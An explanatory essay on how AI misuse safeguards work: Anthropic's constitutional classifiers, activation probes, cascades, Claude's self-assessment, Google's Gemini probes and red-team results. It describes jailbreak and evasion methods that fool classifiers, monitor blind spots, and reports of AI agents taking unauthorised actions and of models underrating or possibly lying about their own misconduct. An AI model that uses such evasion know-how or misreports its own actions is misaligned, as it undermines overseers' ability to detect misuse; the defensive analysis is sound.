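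The defender's side of the calculation changes even more. The spam filter could calculate its best response because the possible changes were few and their costs known. Nobody can list all the ways of rewording a request to a chatbot, so synthetic variants serve as a rough sample of the sum in the formula, and they cover only techniques already seen. A spammer also has to alter each message, whereas one person can find a universal jailbreak and publish it for thousands of others to use with almost no effort. A retrained classifier may then have to withstand the most persistent attacker, even if most people would have given up after a few attempts.

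## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers specifically to stop universal jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who introduced the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore worried more about jailbreaks that reliably extract detailed answers to nearly every question in the field than about those that extract a single answer. The company has since changed the training data, the thresholds, the text the classifiers read and the number of layers, and has published test results for several versions.

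### Written rules as a source of training data

A constitution in this sense is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content that a classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. It allows explanations of common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn such a list into a classifier in five steps:

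1. A language model with no training in refusing harmful requests writes requests for every category on both sides of the list.
2. The model answers them, and another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Software varies the examples without changing their meaning, for instance by translating them, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
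5. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and trains a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

The rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues also uses a language model to generate more examples, but it needs an attack that has already happened. Because a constitution describes subjects, the operator can use it to train a classifier before the first attack. To cover a new danger or stop blocking a harmless topic, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. The team uses the constitution's list of allowed content to generate harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues found this list essential for keeping refusals low.

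The first system's output classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts off the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. A long answer therefore offers thousands of chances for a false alarm, much as ten attempts at a task did in Gao's test. To account for this, training starts by evaluating each token's score separately and gradually shifts to evaluating the highest score so far, which determines whether the answer is cut off.

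### The first generation

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An automated grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports.

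Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader more than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that scored points but weren't very useful. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had fired.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a general chatbot, so the test showed only that a very strict version could withstand red teaming.

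The team then expanded the list of harmless content, added more ways of varying the examples, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller language model. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the new version refused about 1.74% of production traffic. It also stopped more of a sample of the recorded attacks than the prototype. A higher threshold alone could not have both reduced refusals and stopped more attacks, so the retraining must have improved the ROC curve, at least for those attacks. But the testers had aimed them at the prototype, which probably made them easier for its successor to stop. Since the team changed data, model and thresholds together, the results do not show how much each change contributed.

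Anthropic's best-known figures come from another version, trained on the constitution for chemical weapons only. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. The refusal estimate is based on 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The team had chosen the two classifiers' thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals in longer public chatbot conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

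In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to attack a version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. Anthropic based its analysis on the 339 who got past at least one of the eight questions and together spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a technique that Anthropic considered a borderline case of one.

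The challenge made the attackers' work easier because a grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have retrained them after seeing what worked. But a real attacker has more than a week. The testers, questions and rewards differed too much from those of the bug bounty for an exact comparison. Still, testers took only about 3,700 hours to break a version that ordinary people could use, so the prototype's record is weak evidence about its successors.

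### Reading the answer together with the request

Anthropic deployed upgraded classifiers in May 2025. According to its safeguards report that month, the company's own rules required protection that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The American and British governments' AI testing bodies helped check this. Anthropic gave them design documents, unguarded models and direct access to the classifiers' scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic repaired some weaknesses individually, but it restructured the whole system in response to one attack because a patch would have left similar attacks open.

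Cunningham and colleagues' paper on the second generation reports two classes of evasion. One conceals the request from the input classifier, and the other makes the answer look harmless to a classifier that checks it without the request. These disguises also make the main model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. This loss resembles W, the penalty in Dalvi and colleagues' model for each change a spammer makes to a message. The large gap between the two attack scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

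Cunningham and colleagues used the exchange classifier against both classes of evasion. It evaluates the answer together with the request, first scoring the request alone and then the answer in batches as the main model generates it. They reused the ordinary input classifier without any special training, so the gain came from giving it the answer as well as the request.

In the comparison, the exchange classifier replaced both older classifiers. It used about 50% more compute because a fairly large model now read the answers instead of a smaller one. The team measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the 13 attacks on the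 older design obtained answers to all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two attacks on the new design also obtained all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A cheaper first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The larger classifier determines which exchanges are refused, so they set its threshold to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The smaller one only passes flagged exchanges to the larger one, so they lowered its threshold until it flagged the vast majority of stored red-team attacks, and accepted that it would also flag about a tenth of all traffic.

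The arithmetic shows why this is affordable. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one. If the larger one costs 1, the average exchange costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Lowering its threshold further, until it passed on 20% of traffic, would raise the average only to about 0.53. The whole arrangement cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade was not the main reason. A newer second-stage model with more efficient software reduced the cost threefold without it, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

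### Probes on the model's own activations

The first stage still had to read every exchange as text. A linear probe on the main model's activations does not. At each token t it calculates

z_t = w·ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The result is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

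Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token. Two conversations can open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% verdict on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot cause an alarm, and weight the error at each position by

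weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s), summed over all positions s,

where z̄_t is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then score the innocent opening low at almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm dominates the total and training corrects it.

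The team tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of the public conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the larger text classifier. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Its mistakes also tended to differ from the text classifier's more than two text classifiers' mistakes differed from each other, and averaging its score with the text classifier's worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this average using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

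In the final system, the probe follows every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then decides on the combined score

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

It refused 0.05% of production traffic, so fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The table compares the four designs and gives each one's compute relative to the older pair of classifiers.

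| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

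The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the first cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The same announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design to cover all four kinds of weapon, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. It is higher than the rates of the two systems just before it, at 0.05% of exchanges compared with 0.036% for the first cascade. Part of that difference may come from the traffic, since the systems guarded different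 models at different times.

These refusal rates include justified refusals, so the false-positive rates are at most about as high. They are also averages over everything people ask. Sharma and colleagues had already found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and a biologist may be refused far more often than 0.05% of the time. Anthropic later tried to reduce this problem by rewriting its biology constitution.

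Duan's results on model updates suggest that Anthropic also has to check the probe, and probably retrain it, whenever it changes Claude.

### How the errors of two layers combine

Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and each flag 1% of harmless traffic. If the system refuses when either fires, an attack gets through only when both miss it:

share missed = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A missed).

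If the two detectors' misses are independent, the share of attacks that both miss is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If detector B misses half of what detector A misses, the share is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. Adding B then halves the misses, though the operator may have hoped for a tenfold reduction. In a cascade, the system refuses only when both detectors fire, so an attack gets through if either one misses it. The table gives the results for both arrangements.

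| | Refuse if either fires: attacks missed | Harmless flagged | Refuse only if both fire: attacks missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
| Each detector repeats half of the other's errors | 5% | 1.5% | 15% | 0.5% |

Shared misses do the most damage when detectors work in parallel, so an operator adding a parallel detector should look for one that misses different attacks. In a cascade, shared false alarms do the most damage, and it is more important that the second stage clears harmless items the first stage wrongly flags. Shared misses slightly reduce the total number of misses in a cascade, because an attack that has already escaped the first stage cannot escape again at the second.

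The first generation is a real example of parallel layers. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the bug-bounty queries against different parts of the system. About 14% succeeded when the model had only its own refusal training, 2% when the input classifier was added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had escaped the input classifier. The paper compares its layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which let an attack through only where their holes line up. An attacker who knows the design will search for those places.

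The weighted sum in the final system lies between these arrangements. A very high score from the probe can outweigh mild doubt from the text classifier, and vice versa. This applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates, so the system relies heavily on the low threshold for escalation. The probe keeps scoring the answer as it grows, so it may react once the harmful part appears. If it never reacts, only a separate layer, such as a check on the finished answer, can detect the attack.

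### How far the testing supports the claim of robustness

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic calls this the lowest successful attack rate of any approach it has tested.

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first cascade, a difference at least this favourable to it would appear by chance about half the time. If the exchange classifier were as vulnerable as the older design, the drop between them would appear about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the older design had 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce that difference less than 5% of the time. The second generation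 is therefore probably harder to break than the first, but the data do not show that the probes made it harder still. These calculations treat every query as a separate trial, but one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the uncertainty is greater than they suggest.

For the same reason, the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence. Testers found four in 695,000 queries to the older design. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about 32% of the time.

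Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the first cascade and the final system. They replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with their grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The samples and criteria should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems, but the lower pay for partial success may have kept some attacks out of the figures.

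#### What counts as universal

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a field, but their headline result counts only attacks that elicit answers to all eight questions. The one vulnerability in the final system elicited answers to at least six, which might be just as useful to someone who could find the rest in a library.

This arguably matters because a weapon requires many correct steps. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But independence is doubtful, because a technique that beats the classifier on one question about a subject will often beat it on the next. An attacker can also retry a failed question.

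Anthropic's threat model depends on a related assumption, stated in a February 2026 risk report, that a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company therefore gives priority to attacks that last and that leave the model's abilities intact, but it admits that it cannot be confident in this assumption. If one long session were enough to produce a workable plan, a jailbreak that lasted only an afternoon would matter much more, and Anthropic says it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

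#### Who did the testing

The published rates come from bounty participants, and more capable attackers have done better. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper gives no comparable expert result for the final system. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Two months earlier, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that the institute had found safeguards were improving, but its testers could still bypass every system they tried.

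By February 2026, Anthropic's bounty had averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025 and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In the risk report, Anthropic says that it had learned of jailbreaks from the bounty and from outside red teamers, and had repaired all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It knew of no universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search would find, but concedes that it would struggle to learn what is traded in private markets. In June 2026, the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model, and described a reported bypass as potentially narrow (Willison, 2026).

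These statements are compatible if the system makes jailbreaks rare, hard to develop and short-lived without eliminating them. That is still useful, but how long each jailbreak lasts then matters as much as how often somebody finds one. Anthropic had earlier predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, but it has not published the repair times outsiders would need to judge how close it came.

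#### Traffic that the classifiers never saw

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, where it also downgraded a verdict from February. The classifiers' recall on that traffic was zero, whatever their thresholds. The users were contractors rather than anonymous members of the public, which presumably lowered the risk. Neither the robustness figures from red teaming nor the refusal figures would have revealed the gap, because both are measured with the classifiers running.

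Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar lesson from bugs that acted as jailbreaks during development, and recommend testing the service end to end. Anthropic also sends identical test prompts through the cloud platforms that offer Claude, to check that the classifiers block the same content on each.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work and programming. Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long inputs, since people give Gemini whole codebases of up to about a million tokens.

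A simple linear probe that averages its score over the input missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, because a few harmful sentences hardly move the average. A probe that uses the highest score anywhere in the input avoids this problem, but one version wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The selected design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, although it was trained only on short ones. Training on long inputs also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

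When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Anthropic's system always consults the text classifier before it refuses, whereas Google's cascade can decide a case on a high enough probe score alone.

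Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic about attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreaks, but 42% of attacks that another language model had disguised individually. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the disguised attacks. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite arguments that this may be impossible.

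Google counted individual requests that escaped detection, while Anthropic counted attacks that produced detailed answers to at least six of eight questions, which is much harder to achieve. The 42% therefore does not show that Google's probes are weaker than Anthropic's. Google's study also covers only what users send. If a disguised request passes such a probe, a classifier that reads both sides of the exchange might still block the answer.

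## Adding a check after the answer: Claude's self-assessment

Anthropic's rules for users forbid many things besides help with weapons, including fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. To detect violations in real time, the company uses prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, each of which looks for particular types of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. In June 2026 it added a more general layer, in which the Claude model that held a conversation also judges it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this layer, which helps staff decide which conversations to investigate but does not block anything.

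### A short instruction after each response

After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. In its verdict, Claude indicates whether the user may have asked for something harmful, names the type of harm, scores how urgently a person should review the case, records any refusal, and explains the judgement in one sentence. The user doesn't see the instruction or the verdict, and the system leaves both out of the rest of the conversation.

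新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) describes two examples that Anthropic published. In one, a user who claimed to be preparing a company security exercise got Claude to write what amounted to ransomware. In its verdict, Claude named the violation, recorded that it had not refused, and gave the conversation the top priority of 10. In the other, Claude refused but still assigned a priority of 5. Recording refused requests is useful because the same user may try again in different words.

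The check takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. As a language model reads text, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token, stores them in the KV cache, and reuses them to produce later tokens. When Claude finishes an answer, the cache covers nearly everything the verdict depends on, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate the verdict. A separate classifier has different parameters and cannot use Claude's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

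Suppose a conversation has 10,000 tokens, the instruction has 50 and the verdict has 10. Self-assessment processes 60 new tokens, while a separate classifier processes at least 10,000. The ratio in compute is smaller, because a separate classifier can be a much smaller model. In production, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run Claude, according to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), another Chinese-language article. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's probe-based classifiers and far below the 23.7% of the first Constitutional Classifiers.

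The instruction can be short because Claude learned the detailed rules in training. According to AI寒武纪, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote verdicts for Claude to imitate. The team calculated the training error only on the verdict. Training on the whole conversation could also have taught Claude to reproduce harmful requests or changed how it answers them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using a valid format, identifying violations and their categories and subcategories, reporting refusals correctly, and giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's.

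### What the detection rates measure

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5, using the verdicts of a stronger prompted classifier as the reference labels. A prompted classifier is a language model that follows written instructions on what to flag. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

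The 78% is therefore a rate of agreement, and the true recall may be different. Let r be the share of truly harmful conversations that the reference classifier flags, and u the share of the remaining harmful ones that self-assessment flags. If self-assessment catches 78% of the reference classifier's correct flags, its true recall is

0.78·r + u·(1 − r).

With r at 80%, recall is 78% if self-assessment does equally well on the conversations that the reference classifier missed, but only about 62% if it misses all of them. Claude learned from a stronger model's verdicts, so it may well miss some of what that model misses. If the reference classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation and self-assessment correctly doesn't, that counts as a miss and makes self-assessment look worse than it is.

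Agreement is still useful because it shows that a check that adds under 2% overhead can reproduce most decisions of a stronger classifier that has to reread everything. Measuring true recall would require people to label a random sample, which would have to be very large for rare harms.

Two further experiments suggest the method relies on Claude's general understanding. AI寒武纪 reports that when the researchers tested four sizes of model at the same 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. (The 96% and Fable 5's 78% presumably come from different test sets.) The researchers also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training data, and recall on the missing category hardly fell, staying above 80% for fraud. Sangfor's much smaller guard benefited far less from training on other threats. A large model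 can already recognize fraud, so the training mainly has to teach it when and how to report it.

### A million conversations a day

If self-assessment screened a million conversations a day and one in 1,000 was harmful, it would correctly flag about 780 and, at a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful, so blocking them all would mostly disrupt harmless ones. Anthropic's probe-based system, with a refusal rate of 0.05%, would refuse only 500 of a million exchanges, some of them justifiably.

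Reviewers could not read 10,000 false alarms a day either, since at five minutes each that would take more than 800 hours. But a review team can start with the highest-priority conversations and stop when it runs out of time, whereas a blocking system has to act on every flag. The usefulness of review therefore depends mostly on how many of the conversations at the top of the list are harmful, which the 1% figure does not determine.

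Combining verdicts improves the list further. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and refers any organisation with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team, according to AI寒武纪. For example, a rule might select any account with at least three flags in a day. If an account has 20 harmless conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would select it on about one day in 1,000. The rule would almost certainly select an account with ten harmful conversations in a day, each with a 78% chance of a flag.

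Real false alarms are less independent than this. A security company may trigger them constantly because its ordinary work resembles an attack, and a large customer will get more flags than a small one even if both are harmless. Anthropic can reduce the problem for authorised security testers by listing the software they may examine in a note added to the instruction. Claude then accepts work on the listed targets but still flags attacks on others.

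### Blocking compared with after-the-fact review

Self-assessment performed poorly when the researchers tested it as a blocking system, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to AI寒武纪, this is because attackers can immediately see which request triggered a block and keep changing the wording until something works. Silent review gives them no such feedback.

Retries help the attacker when a system blocks the attempts it detects, but they help the defender when the system silently flags those attempts for review. Suppose each attempt has an independent 78% chance of detection. An attacker who makes five attempts has a 71% chance of getting at least one past a blocking system. Under silent review, the chance that at least one of the five raises a flag is more than 99.9%. In practice the attempts would resemble each other, which would weaken both effects but not reverse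 them.

The disadvantage of review is that the user already has the answer. In the ransomware example, the user still had the code despite the priority of 10. Review therefore works better against misuse that needs many conversations, such as a fraud operation, than against harm that could follow from a single answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn suspected violators or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, which can interrupt an operation that is still under way.

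Staff can also repeat a review if the first one was inadequate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some tests with internet access, and a scan of those found a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

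A repeat review requires records. Constantin reports that the setting that stopped Anthropic's biology classifiers from running on contractors' conversations also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers had to return to the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in that period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

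Some business customers do not let Anthropic keep their conversations. For them, the company opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

Review can also intrude on users' privacy. A false alarm may lead a stranger to read the conversation, though it does not interrupt the user. 新智元 describes an angry response to Anthropic's announcement, including a commenter who argued that users should decide for themselves what is ethical. 新智元 also complained that the system had run silently for four months. The silence keeps attackers from learning what triggers a flag, but it also keeps innocent users from discovering and appealing mistaken flags.

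### What the layer found

Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, Zhang and colleagues report. AI寒武纪 gives several examples of what it found:

- One customer using Claude through its programming interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
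- In September, a group was using the coding tool Claude Code to automate scams that win a victim's trust before taking their money.
- Some users tried to extract Claude's reasoning in order to train other models on it.
- Some AI agents built on Claude had taken actions that their users had not authorised.

These finds are good evidence that the older classifiers had gaps. They are weaker evidence about the recall of self-assessment, because a detector can find a very large operation by catching a small share of its violations. A detector that caught 1% of the 100,000 violations would still have flagged a single customer 1,000 times.

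Anthropic also used the new layer to improve its other classifiers. A dedicated classifier's confident mistakes are hard to find from its own scores, which was the weak point of OpenAI's active-learning loop, but a second detector can help reveal them. If Claude assigns a conversation a high priority and the dedicated classifier gives it a low score, one of them is probably wrong, and a reviewer can decide which. The conversation then becomes a training example, labeled harmful if the classifier missed it and harmless if Claude raised a false alarm.

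The reviewer's decision matters because if the operator used Claude's verdicts as labels without checking them, the dedicated classifier would learn Claude's mistakes. The two layers would then miss more of the same attacks, and having both would be less useful. Even with careful review, attacks that both layers miss never enter the training data this way, so the operator still needs outside reports, investigations and red teaming. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company used what it learned from them to strengthen its safeguards.

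### Can a misled model judge its own conversation?

An attacker who persuades Claude to help may also have persuaded it that the conversation is harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small separate classifier understands less, but the argument or false identity that misled Claude may not affect it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

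There is good evidence that a model can recognise harm it has failed to refuse. The ransomware conversation is one example, and an earlier study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), found the same pattern in other models. Asking a general-purpose language model whether a request was harmful worked much better than using specialised misuse detectors. But the general models often answered requests they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Recognising harm and refusing it are thus partly separate abilities, so asking a model about harm after it answers can catch some of what it failed to refuse.

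The separation is incomplete, however. In the blocking test, self-assessment missed about 68% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (54 of every 79). The output classifier in the first Constitutional Classifiers missed about a quarter of the bug-bounty attacks that had escaped the input classifier. The tests differed, and attackers who could see each block had an advantage they would not have against silent review. Still, 68% is a poor result for a second layer, and it fits O'Shei's concern.

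The 78% detection rate cannot remove that concern, because the reference classifier can also flag conversations in which Claude refused. Claude has already recognised the problem in most of those, so self-assessment should catch them easily. If half the flagged conversations were refusals and self-assessment caught 95% of them, it would have caught only 61% of the flagged conversations in which Claude complied.

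Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment as one layer among several and keeps it out of real-time blocking. Zhang and colleagues call the verdict preliminary and expect it to improve as Claude does. That expectation seems reasonable for misuse by people, because a more capable model should be better at noticing that a series of innocent-looking requests adds up to a fraud. The experiment with four model sizes supports this.

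The argument is weaker when the misconduct is the model's own. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models' reports of their own misbehaviour with what they had actually done. The models rated nearly every case as low severity and never rated one as high. Only one of 478 reports matched the true severity. Claude's training on a teacher's priority scores should reduce such underrating. But AI寒武纪 points out that a future model that deceived users in its answers could also lie in its assessments, and greater capability might make those lies harder to detect.

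## Claude Fable 5: a cyber classifier tightened and a biology classifier loosened

Anthropic still relies on blocking classifiers where one answer could do serious damage, because by the time a conversation is reviewed, the user already has the answer. In the summer of 2026 it retrained two of these classifiers for Claude Fable 5. It tightened the cyber classifier after outside researchers got past it. Five weeks later it loosened the biology classifier, which had been blocking ordinary questions about symptoms and school biology.

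### A launch with a wide margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. On Fable 5, Anthropic ran classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

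Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
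| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

Most of the safety margin falls in the low-risk category. Anthropic does not consider requests in this category very worrying, but it blocks many of them so that it misses fewer high-risk ones. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

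A simple model shows what the margin does. Suppose every request that Anthropic really wants to stop scores at least h, and the threshold is t = h − m, where m is the width of the margin. A disguise that lowers scores by d gets a request through if its original score was below

t + d = h − m + d.

Requests that scored h or more can get through only if d is larger than m. With h at 0.8 and a margin of 0.3, the classifier fires at 0.5. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 lets through requests that would otherwise score between 0.5 and 0.7, all of which are in the margin. One that lowers scores by 0.4 also lets through some that would otherwise score above 0.8. Real disguises do not lower every score by the same amount, and one that makes a harmful request look entirely ordinary will get past any margin narrow enough to leave the product usable.

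In launch tests, bug-bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner got no help with single harmful requests about planning attacks or writing exploits, even when it used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic published no results for a narrower margin, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the extra blocking.

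### What the fallbacks cost

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate can be much higher for a small group of users. For example, if security and biology work made up 4% of sessions, and the safeguards fired in 95% of those but only 1% of the others, the overall rate would still be about 4.8%.

In an independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection. The test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. They blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about giraffes and natural selection. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

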